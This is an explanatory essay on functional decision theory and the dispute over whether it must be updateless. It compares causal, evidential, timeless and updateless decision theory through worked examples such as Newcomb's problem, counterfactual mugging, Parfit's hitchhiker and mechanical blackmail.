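# What Counts as Functional Decision Theory, and Whether It Must Be Updateless

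## Acts, observations and predictors: the background

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses the output of the mathematical function by which it makes decisions, whereas older theories have it choose a physical act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented FDT as a single theory, but people close to its origin have since read the name in two ways. Both readings appear in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation, posted by Rob Bensinger, between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where FDT originated, and two philosophers from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Abram Demski of MIRI said that FDT "may or may not be updateless". An updateless theory has the agent compare its options as they stood before it observed anything, so possibilities it has since ruled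 out still count. On Demski's reading, the name also covers theories that let the agent update on its evidence first, such as Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. Bensinger thought the name was never meant to be that broad.

The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the two theories that FDT was meant to replace, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and the puzzles about prediction on which they disagree.

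### Expected utility and two kinds of "if"

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. Paul Weirich uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* (revised in 2024) to explain why decision theorists work with expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if one performs the act. Suppose that passing is worth 10 units to the student, that the effort of studying is worth −1, and that his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 40% if he does not. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

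Yudkowsky and Soares write the general rule like this:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a stands for an act, x for whatever the agent has observed so far, and o₁, o₂ and so on for the possible outcomes. U(oⱼ) is the utility of an outcome, i.e. how much the agent values it. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent performs a after observing x, and Σⱼ sums over all the outcomes. The agent should perform the act with the highest total. CDT and EDT share all of this but differ on what the hooked arrow means, that is, on how to interpret "if I do a".

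Under EDT it means conditioning. The agent supposes that she performs the act, treats this as a piece of news, and revises every probability that the news bears on:

EDT: EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | OBS = x, ACT = a) · U(oⱼ)

OBS and ACT are variables for the agent's observations and her act, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of S given A is the probability of both S and A divided by the probability of A. So the agent cannot condition on an act she is certain she will not perform, because she would be dividing by zero. EDT leaves such acts out of the comparison.

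Conditioning keeps every correlation, whatever its source. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, then heads on the next toss becomes more likely, although the first toss does nothing to the second. A causal decision theorist objects that choice should attend only to what an act would bring about. Her "if" is an intervention:

CDT: EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | OBS = x, do(ACT = a)) · U(oⱼ)

The only new symbol is do, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applying it requires a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. We set ACT to the value a, cut the arrows into ACT, and follow the arrows out of it, recomputing each variable they reach. Variables that are not downstream of ACT keep the probabilities they had.

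Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two suppositions with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. The difference matters when something valuable correlates with an act without being caused by it. In most ordinary decisions it is harmless, because the things that correlate with an act are its effects.

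### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard case of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, her predictions have been right 99% of the time. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

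| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. An agent who follows EDT conditions on each act in turn. Given that she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, and given that she two-boxes, with probability 0.01:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

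She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their discussion of EDT, but this is a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

An agent who follows CDT starts from some probability p that box B is full. Her act does not lie upstream of the box in the causal graph, so the intervention leaves p alone whichever act she considers:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

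Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. An agent who foresees that she will reason this way should expect the predictor to have foreseen it too, so she should set p at about 0.01. By her calculation, one-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. At that value of p, the two theories agree on what two-boxing is worth but disagree about one-boxing, which is worth $990,000 on one kind of "if" and $10,000 on the other.

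The two-boxer's argument that taking both boxes is better, whatever the opaque one contains, looks much like the lazy student's. She replies that the student's act influences his result, whereas hers does not influence what is in the box. One-boxers answer that they end up far richer. Causal decision theorists, Weirich reports, reply that the case happens to reward irrational people. Some concede that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, but still hold that two-boxing is the rational act afterwards. They therefore judge an act separately from the disposition to perform it, and much of the later argument about FDT concerns whether the two can be judged separately.

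The puzzle arises even when the predictor is far from infallible. If she is right with probability q whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility when q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, that is, when q is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the same threshold and concludes that a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough for the theories to disagree.

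### One function, run in two places

Lewis's main purpose was to show that Newcomb's problem is already familiar as the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payoffs so that each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. These are the same four payoffs as in the table above, with the other player's choice replacing the contents of box B.

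Lewis connects Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma in a few steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. No one has to believe the prediction either, since a machine could fill the box according to the result of a process that would justify making one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. Another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner, can serve as the most readily available replica. Lewis defects and takes both boxes, however alike the two players may be, because in each case he gets a thousand more than he would by choosing otherwise.

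If the other player is an exact psychological twin, who reasons from the same considerations in the same way, an agent following CDT still defects, by the same arithmetic as before. An agent following EDT cooperates, because her cooperating is conclusive evidence that her twin does too, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the agent to cooperate, but for a different reason. They describe her reasoning as a decision function, a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns a choice. The twin computes the same function on the same input and must get the same output, so the two outcomes in which the players choose differently cannot occur. If the agent thinks of herself as settling what the function returns, she settles both players' choices.

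Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, after the grammatical mood of "if it were so". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, even if the two differ in design and are on opposite sides of the globe. The inference can fail if, for example, a cosmic ray upsets a circuit, so its strength depends on how reliable the calculators are.

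Yudkowsky and Soares rule out a common cause for the agreement by placing the second calculator on the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays still agree, even though these calculators lack the shared history that any two calculators on Earth have. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different, so her note depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively. Mere correlation does not qualify. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

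The predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the calculators. She uses a model of the agent, and to the extent that the model is accurate, it gives the same output as the agent's decision function. Her prediction therefore depends subjunctively on that function, even though the agent's choice of boxes has no causal effect on the prediction.

This relation is difficult to use. To weigh defection, the agent must ask what would follow if her decision function returned "defect". If the function in fact returns "cooperate", she is supposing a mathematical falsehood, as if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that nobody has a good model of such suppositions. In a mathematical proof, anything follows from a falsehood, so the agent could conclude that box B would be empty and equally that it would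 be full. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account, but they regard the problem as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The gap is real, but it does little to decide between the two readings of FDT's name, since the agent chooses the output of a function on both.

### Observation, prior and policy

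The two readings differ in how they treat observations. For example, a commuter must decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Over 100 typical mornings, it rains on 30. The sky is dark at breakfast on 24 of those 30 mornings and on 16 of the 70 dry ones. Carrying the umbrella lowers his utility by 2, and getting soaked lowers it by 10.

Before he looks out of the window, his probability of rain is 30%. This is his prior, the probability he holds before the observation. The observation is whether the sky is dark or clear. If it is dark, he updates by discarding the 60 clear mornings and keeping the 40 dark ones. It rains on 24 of those 40, so his probability of rain rises to 60%. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected loss of 6, against 2 for carrying it, so he carries it. If the sky is clear, his probability of rain falls to 10% and the expected loss from leaving the umbrella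 falls to 1, so he leaves it.

He could also settle the matter the night before. A policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, and with two skies and two actions he has four to choose from. Computed from the prior, their expected costs per morning are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always carry | 2.0 |
| Never carry | 3.0 |
| Carry only under a dark sky | 1.4 |
| Carry only under a clear sky | 3.6 |

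The best policy has him do exactly what he would have done if he had looked at the sky and updated before choosing. This is because what happens to him on a dark morning depends only on what he does on dark mornings, and likewise for clear ones. He can therefore find the best policy by picking the best action for each sky separately.

A predictor can break that separation. Suppose a neighbour offers the commuter a lift on clear mornings, but only if she expects him to carry an umbrella on dark ones. What he would do on dark mornings now affects how he fares on clear ones, and he may ignore that effect if he looks out of the window and rules out the other weather before deciding. Both formulas given earlier contain the term OBS = x, so an agent following CDT or EDT conditions on her observations before comparing her options. Theories of this kind are called updateful. The dispute about FDT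 is over whether a theory that chooses the output of a decision function can be updateful and still count as FDT.

Three names recur throughout that dispute:

- Updateless decision theory (UDT) comes from Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The name became attached to the idea afterwards.
- Timeless decision theory (TDT) is due to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The publication is Yudkowsky (2010), *Timeless Decision Theory*, which MIRI issued under its former name, the Singularity Institute, but Dai was already referring to the theory as unpublished work in 2009.
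- Functional decision theory (FDT) is the name that Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017. It still served as the name of a single theory in July 2026, in the post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, where FDT is "the main LessWrong-style decision theory".

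## Timeless and updateless decision theory: the two predecessors

Dai wrote his 2009 post on UDT partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. Yudkowsky replied the same month with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), and the longer paper followed a year later. In both theories the agent chooses what a computation returns, but only a TDT agent updates on her observations first. Updating makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, since the agent has seen nothing that bears on what is in box B. It does make a difference in the counterfactual mugging problem, and perhaps in Parfit's hitchhiker.

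### The output as a node in a graph

TDT adds nodes to the causal graphs that CDT uses. Yudkowsky argues for this with another pair of distant calculators, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state of each but has not worked out the product. By the standard rules for causal graphs, seeing one display should not help her predict the other, because she already knows everything upstream of both. Yet it does. Yudkowsky infers that the graph lacks a common parent for the two displays, so he adds a node for the result of the multiplication. The observer can also reason backwards from the displays to this node. If two calculators out of three show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, she will conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and suspect a fault in the third.

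The agent's decision gets a node of the same kind, standing for what Yudkowsky calls "the fixed output of a fixed computation". Call it N. In Newcomb's problem two arrows lead out of N, one to the agent's act and one to the simulation by which the predictor foresees it. In the notation used earlier, the formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is:

TDT: EU(a) = Σⱼ P(N = a ↪ oⱼ | rest of universe) · U(oⱼ)

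The hooked arrow again stands for an intervention, but on N, whereas CDT intervenes on the physical act. The agent first draws the graph, with nodes for any computations whose results she does not know. She then conditions on what she does know, including the starting state of her own computation. Then she sets N to each possible output in turn and follows the arrows out of it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting N to "take one box" means that box B is full with probability 0.99. She therefore gets the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

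She therefore takes her observations into account before she compares her options. Yudkowsky uses this order because many facts about a person, such as her education, correlate with her decision. Once she has conditioned on the starting state of her computation, those facts give her no further information about its output, so she can imagine a different output without also imagining a different education.

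The same feature separates TDT from EDT. In a case that Yudkowsky adapts from earlier philosophers, a gene disposes people to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects slightly against them. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of an abscess. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. An agent who simply conditions on her act will avoid gum, because chewing would be evidence that she carries the gene. A TDT agent sets N instead. The gene may determine which computation her brain runs, but it cannot alter what a given computation returns, so no arrow leads from the gene to N. Setting N therefore leaves her probability of carrying the gene unchanged, and she chews.

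The 2010 paper states the procedure only in words and defers the formal algorithm. Its wording also differs from the previous year's formula, because the agent now evaluates expected utility "conditional upon" her computation's output, with no mention of surgery on the graph. Conditioning and intervening usually give the same result, because N has no incoming arrows for an intervention to cut. But they can give different results when the agent has already observed something downstream of N, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

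### Dai's first formula

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai takes the perspective of an algorithm with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. Dai asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue accordingly. So will any program that calls a different subroutine S′, if S′ is logically equivalent to S. We can regard the physical universe as one such program, with the agent as a subroutine.

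Since the agent does not know which program the universe is, it works with a list of candidates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. E₁ is a complete history of how P₁ might run, E₂ a history for P₂, and so on down the list. The agent then returns the output Y with the highest value of:

UDT: EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

The sum runs over all combinations of histories. P_Y is the probability the agent assigns to a combination, supposing that S returns Y on input X. These probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a method of reasoning about unproved mathematics that nobody had. UDT in this form uses the subroutine in place of TDT's graph surgery, so it needs no causal graph but depends on an unsolved problem.

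The prior in this formula is part of U. Dai explains that if the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, the agent can split U into a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run. The expected utility of an output is then an average over all the candidate worlds, weighted by those probabilities. These weights are the prior. They belong to the description of what the agent cares about, and the agent's observations do not change them.

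The agent uses the observation X only to identify which output it is now choosing, the output of S on X. If a program never calls S on X and does not otherwise depend on that output, its history will be the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison. Dai points out that the agent does not need to set that program's probability to zero and scale up the probabilities of the others.

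Dai uses an example to answer the worry that such an agent would never learn anything. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its predictions are scored by a logarithmic rule. The agent's answer to the input "red, red" affects its score only in the possible runs that begin with two reds. Across those runs the best answer is 3/8, the share of red among the remaining balls. A Bayesian who had updated on the two draws would give the same figure, so updating makes no difference here, as in the example of the commuter with his umbrella.

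In this first formula, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. In a later version, which McAllister (2011) states formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Both versions give the same answers to the problems below.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a predictor called Omega, who is known to be honest and extremely accurate. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, explains this arrangement, which she had never heard of, and tells her that the coin landed tails. Nesov adds that she will never meet Omega again, and that the coin is deterministic, so no other version of her is collecting the prize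 in a parallel branch of reality.

| | Heads | Tails | Value from the prior | Value after updating on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fourth column averages the two before it, giving 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. She hears of the deal only after the coin has landed. If she had known about it in advance, she could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which Nesov notes would have been sensible.

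A TDT agent refuses because she has already conditioned on tails, and after tails Omega's prediction doesn't affect how much money anyone gets. She still takes her connection with Omega into account. As in Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from N to both her act and Omega's prediction, so when she sets N to "pay" she also sets the prediction to "she pays". But given tails, setting N to "pay" costs her $100, and setting it to "refuse" costs her nothing.

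A UDT agent finds that her answer matters in both candidate worlds. In the tails world, Omega asks her for money, and in the heads world, Omega computes what she would have said. Both worlds keep their weight of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, and she pays. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a short program (with heads and tails swapped) and observes that the agent must look inside Omega's prediction function to see how accurate it is. The accuracy required to make paying worthwhile is very low. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability r if she would pay and s if she would refuse. Paying is then worth 0.5 × r × $10,000 − $50 and refusing is worth 0.5 × s × $10,000, so she should pay whenever r exceeds s by more than 0.01.

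This makes counterfactual mugging a cleaner test than Newcomb's problem, where CDT and TDT differ over what the agent controls. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski credits TDT with the insights that an agent controls all instances of her computation and that she controls her policy, but he says it lacked updatelessness. Asked for a case that separates an updateful theory that evaluates policies from an updateless one, he names counterfactual mugging.

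The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer differently, as one that "seems undefined". It adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the problem will come up repeatedly, since the agent then improves her prospects in later rounds, but Nesov's version rules out later rounds. A theory without a finished algorithm leaves some room for interpretation, but the 2009 formula leaves little here, because the coin is part of the "rest of universe" on which the agent conditions, and she knows how it landed. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky remarked that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory, and he very probably meant this one.

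UDT's answer has its own weakness in that it depends on what else is in the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent who disregards No-mega because she has in fact met Omega is updating on Omega's arrival, and she then needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. In the exchange, Demski calls the choice of prior, and of how much information to put into it, a basic problem for UDT.

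### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is stranded in the desert and will soon die of thirst. A driver stops who is entirely selfish and excellent at reading faces. He will take her to town only if he expects her to withdraw $100 there and give it to him. Once she is in town, she no longer needs him.

A CDT agent who reaches town will refuse to pay, because paying cannot cause a ride that has already happened. An EDT agent will also refuse, because she already knows she has been rescued and paying would bring her no further good news. The driver foresees this in both cases and leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the problem among those that TDT solves and that CDT and EDT both lose on, and Yudkowsky and Soares later made the same claim for FDT.

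Whether the claim for TDT holds depends on a detail of the procedure that did not matter in counterfactual mugging. The agent in town has observed that she is there. If she updates on that before she compares her options, the rescue seems as settled as the coin was in the mugging, and she should keep her $100, contrary to the claim.

The driver's prediction concerns what her computation will return when its input is "I am in town". So the prediction is downstream of N, and the ride is downstream of the prediction. She has observed an effect of the very node that she is about to set. Let her life be worth $1,000,000 to her, and let the driver's mistakes be so rare that we can round their probability to zero in the desert. There are two ways to go on:

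| | Ride recomputed after setting N | Ride held fixed as observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output "pay" | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| Output "refuse" | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The middle column follows Judea Pearl's method for counterfactuals. The agent uses her evidence to revise her beliefs about the background conditions, such as whether the driver is good at reading faces. She then sets N and recomputes everything downstream of it, including things she has already seen. She pays, because if her computation returned "refuse", the driver would have left her in the desert.

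In the last column, she treats her presence in town as fixed whichever option she considers. She concludes that if she refuses to pay, the driver must have made one of his rare errors, and she keeps the money. (If he never erred, she would be conditioning on an impossible combination, and the value of refusing would be undefined.) An agent who reasons this way almost never gets to town.

Yudkowsky's own statements do not settle which of these is TDT. His 2009 formula is a counterfactual "given" the evidence, and he tells readers to learn the standard way of computing counterfactuals through surgery on graphs. This favours the middle column and supports his claim. In the 2010 wording, the agent evaluates utility conditional on her output, which gives the last column if she also conditions on being in town. A literal reading of "rest of universe" also gives the last column, since the universe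 outside her computation includes the car that brought her. He did say that TDT solves these problems if one sets up the graph correctly, and his claim depends heavily on that condition. It is best read as true of one reasonable way of completing TDT.

Neither way of completing it helps with the mugging. Nothing the agent decides could have affected how the coin landed, so it stays tails when she recomputes the effects of N, and she refuses to pay under both procedures. Yudkowsky could therefore consistently claim that TDT solves the hitchhiker problem while leaving the mugging open, because supposing a different output can change an observation only if that observation is an effect of the agent's decision function.

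This detail does not arise for UDT. The agent in town looks for every place in the candidate worlds where the output of S on the input "in town" makes a difference, and one of those places is the driver's prediction. Returning "pay" gets her rescued, so she pays.

### Adding anthropic reasoning to TDT

Some writers hold that TDT does as well as UDT if the agent also reasons anthropically, i.e. about which of several copies of herself she is. On this view, the agent still updates, but she has learnt less than she thinks.

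Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy of her, tells the copy that the coin landed tails, and observes whether the copy pays. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the real agent to pay. An agent who hears "tails" may therefore be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. If she gives each a probability of one half, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, which is the same as UDT's figure. She has updated on everything she observed, but she observed only an announcement that she would have heard in either world.

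For this to work in general, the addition must do several things. First, it must let her doubt what Omega tells her. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, yet the simulated agent hears something false about the coin. If she assumes Omega is honest with every copy of her, the announcement rules out heads, and paying again only loses her $100.

She must also care about money that goes to someone outside the simulation. If she is simulated and wants only what she herself will enjoy, she gains nothing when that person receives $10,000. Dai's formula avoids this problem because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world.

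Counting copies raises another problem. If the prize is $60 instead of $10,000 and Omega runs two simulations after heads, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $100 = −$20 judged from the prior, so a UDT agent refuses. A TDT agent who hears "tails" could be any of three copies, two of which exist only if the coin landed heads. If she thinks she is equally likely to be each of them, she gives heads a probability of two thirds, and paying appears to be worth ⅔ × $60 − ⅓ × $100, or about $6.67. She therefore pays, and an agent who does this loses money on average. Her mistake is to count the copies twice. By intervening on N she already accounts for what all of them do, so she should not also let their number raise the probability of the world they are in. The addition would have to weight each world by its prior probability, however many copies of her it contains. In the exchange,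 Demski similarly distinguishes an agent who identifies with a single instance, and so has to average over the places where she might be, from one who evaluates an action for all her instances and has "no worries about anthropics".

The hardest requirement comes from predictors that do not simulate anyone. Omega might prove a theorem about the agent's source code, or generalise from people who resemble her. She then cannot be a simulated copy, so seeing tails rules out the heads world. An updateful agent refuses to pay, whereas Dai's agent still pays so long as the prediction depends on her output. To match this, a TDT agent would have to count herself as possibly located in any process whose result depends on her computation, even a few lines of someone else's proof. No observation could then exclude a world in which her answer matters. She would still update, but updating would never change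 her choices, which would be the same as those of a UDT agent who did not update.

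## What the 2017 paper defines

Yudkowsky and Soares list TDT and UDT among the earlier ideas that resemble FDT, but they do not say which of the two FDT follows once the agent has observed something. The word "updateless" does not appear in their paper. Readers have to infer the answer from the formal definition (the fourth numbered equation) and from the problems Yudkowsky and Soares solve with it.

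### Equation (4), symbol by symbol

In a slightly shortened notation, the equation is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(N(x) = a))

The left-hand side is the action the theory recommends to an agent, given three inputs. P is a probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world, G is a graph whose arrows show which of those variables depend on which, and x is her observation history. On the right-hand side, V is the utility of the outcome, E is an expected value computed from P, and argmaxₐ gives the action a that makes this expected value highest.

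N(x) is a variable inside the agent's own model. It stands for the output of FDT when the inputs are P, G and x, and corresponds to TDT's node N. (N(x) is short for a longer expression in which Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs to distinguish the variable's name from its value.) The model therefore contains a variable whose name refers to the whole model. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as harmless. An agent can name a quantity without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

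FDT uses the same do operator as CDT, but some of the arrows in its graph G stand for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares first write a version of the equation without G, using an operator called "true" that would revise P to fit a scenario where a given mathematical sentence holds. They do not know how to define that operator, so they require the graph as an input instead, and they call the discovery of such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. That problem was still open in 2025, when *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* described the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs as "not yet mathematically well-defined". In the decision problems below, it is fairly clear where the arrows should go, so the question of updating can be studied separately.

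The paper's equation for CDT, written in the same way, is:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT differs from this in two ways. It intervenes on the output of a function instead of the physical act, and it drops the term OBS = x. Equation (4) therefore does not condition on x, which appears only in the name of the variable the agent intervenes on. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT conditions on an observation, whereas FDT responds "by changing which node it intervenes upon". The version with the "true" operator and an evidential version they sketch in a footnote also have no separate term for the observation.

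The agent's decision is like filling in one line of a form that has a separate line for every observation she might make. Her actual observation determines which line she fills in. She chooses an entry by considering how things would go on average, according to P, with each possible entry on that line. The average includes cases in which she would have seen something else and used a different line. Dai's first formula for UDT uses its input X in much the same way, to identify the output that the agent is now choosing.

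### The transparent Newcomb problem

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in them before choosing. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to leave behind the $1,000 in box A on seeing two full boxes. Otherwise she has left box B empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona, sees two full boxes.

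In Fiona's model, N(full) is what FDT returns on seeing box B full and N(empty) is what it returns on seeing it empty. The rest of the model consists of a few equations:

- ACCURATE is true with probability 0.99.
- PREDICTION equals N(full) if ACCURATE is true, and is the opposite if it is false.
- BOX B is full if PREDICTION is "one-box", and empty if it is "two-box".
- ACT equals N(full) if box B is full, and N(empty) if it is empty.

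Since Fiona sees a full box, she intervenes on N(full). Let q be her probability that N(empty) is "two-box". Each of her options can then lead to two situations:

| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box B full: $1,000,000 | Box B empty: $1,000 × q | $990,000 + $10q |
| Two-box | Box B empty: $1,000 × q | Box B full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

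One-boxing is better whatever the value of q. (The paper prints "$110,00" where the sum gives $10,010.) Fiona leaves the $1,000, although she can see the million in the other box. If her function returned "two-box", box B would probably be empty, and she would probably never face the choice she is now making.

To find q, we apply the equation to an agent who sees that box B is empty and intervenes on N(empty). The prediction depends only on what she would do if she saw a full box, so this intervention doesn't affect it. Suppose she would take one box if box B were full. Then box B is empty 1% of the time, and taking the $1,000 on those occasions adds $10 to her average. She values two-boxing at $990,010 and one-boxing at $990,000, so she takes both boxes and q is 1. Both values far exceed the $1,000 she can still win because they are averages over everything that P allowed, including the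 case where box B is full, which she can see did not happen.

The calculation holds q fixed while Fiona considers different values of N(full). Schwarz asks whether we can suppose that FDT returned something else in one decision problem and still assume that its outputs in other problems stay the same. In the graph they do, because no arrow connects the two outputs. The assumption makes little difference here, since moving q from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the options by only $980 out of nearly $980,000. It matters much more when several copies of an agent observe different things, and choosing a whole policy is one way to deal with that.

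An updateful variant of the theory restores the missing term:

Updateful FDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(N(x) = a), OBS = x)

The agent still chooses the output of her function, but after each intervention she discards every case in which she would not have seen what she sees. When she sees that box B is full, only two cells of the table remain. If her function returns "one-box", the box is full because the predictor was right, and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "two-box", the box is full because the predictor was wrong, and she gets $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. Agents who follow CDT or EDT calculate the same two payoffs. Such an agent finds box B full only 1% of the time and averages $11,000, while Fiona averages $990,010.

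So Fiona is not using this variant, but she could update in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares call the transparent Newcomb problem "precisely equivalent" to Parfit's hitchhiker, with the full box in place of the ride to town. Fiona could therefore recompute what she has observed, as the hitchhiker could. Seeing a full box, she would revise her probability that the predictor was accurate this time, then recompute the contents of the box for each output. If she had expected to one-box, the full box would be evidence that the predictor was right, and one-boxing would be the better choice. She would take both boxes only if she had already been about 99% sure that she would.

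An updateful agent can therefore one-box too, if she recomputes what she has observed. Fiona's answer rules out the simple updateful variant but does not prove that FDT is updateless.

### Two kinds of blackmail

The mechanical blackmail problem gives stronger evidence. A blackmailer has information that would cost both him and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program himself, and starting it also sends the agent a letter. Since publication would hurt him too, he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay on receiving the letter, and she has now received it.

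In the basic version the blackmailer never errs. Yudkowsky and Soares then let him make mistakes: with probability e, he wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse is going to pay. Fiona has the letter, so she intervenes on N(letter). If it returns "pay", the blackmailer always starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he starts the program only by mistake, and her expected loss is e × $1,000,000. Refusing is better when

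e × $1,000,000 < $1,000, that is, when e is below 0.001, or 0.1%.

With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses. The paper also claims that she would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so by equation (4) she should still refuse. The figure is presumably a mistake for 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average and she does pay.

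Most of the advantage of refusing comes from cases where no letter arrives, so she has nothing to refuse. If N(letter) is "refuse" and e is 0.09%, no letter comes 99.91% of the time. Schwarz objects that the theory here assesses an act by looking at scenarios in which the agent does not perform it. He recommends that its defenders talk only about what would happen if FDT returned "refuse" in that situation, not about what would happen if she refused. This wording fits the equation better than some of the paper's own prose, because the intervention is on N(letter) and not on ACT.

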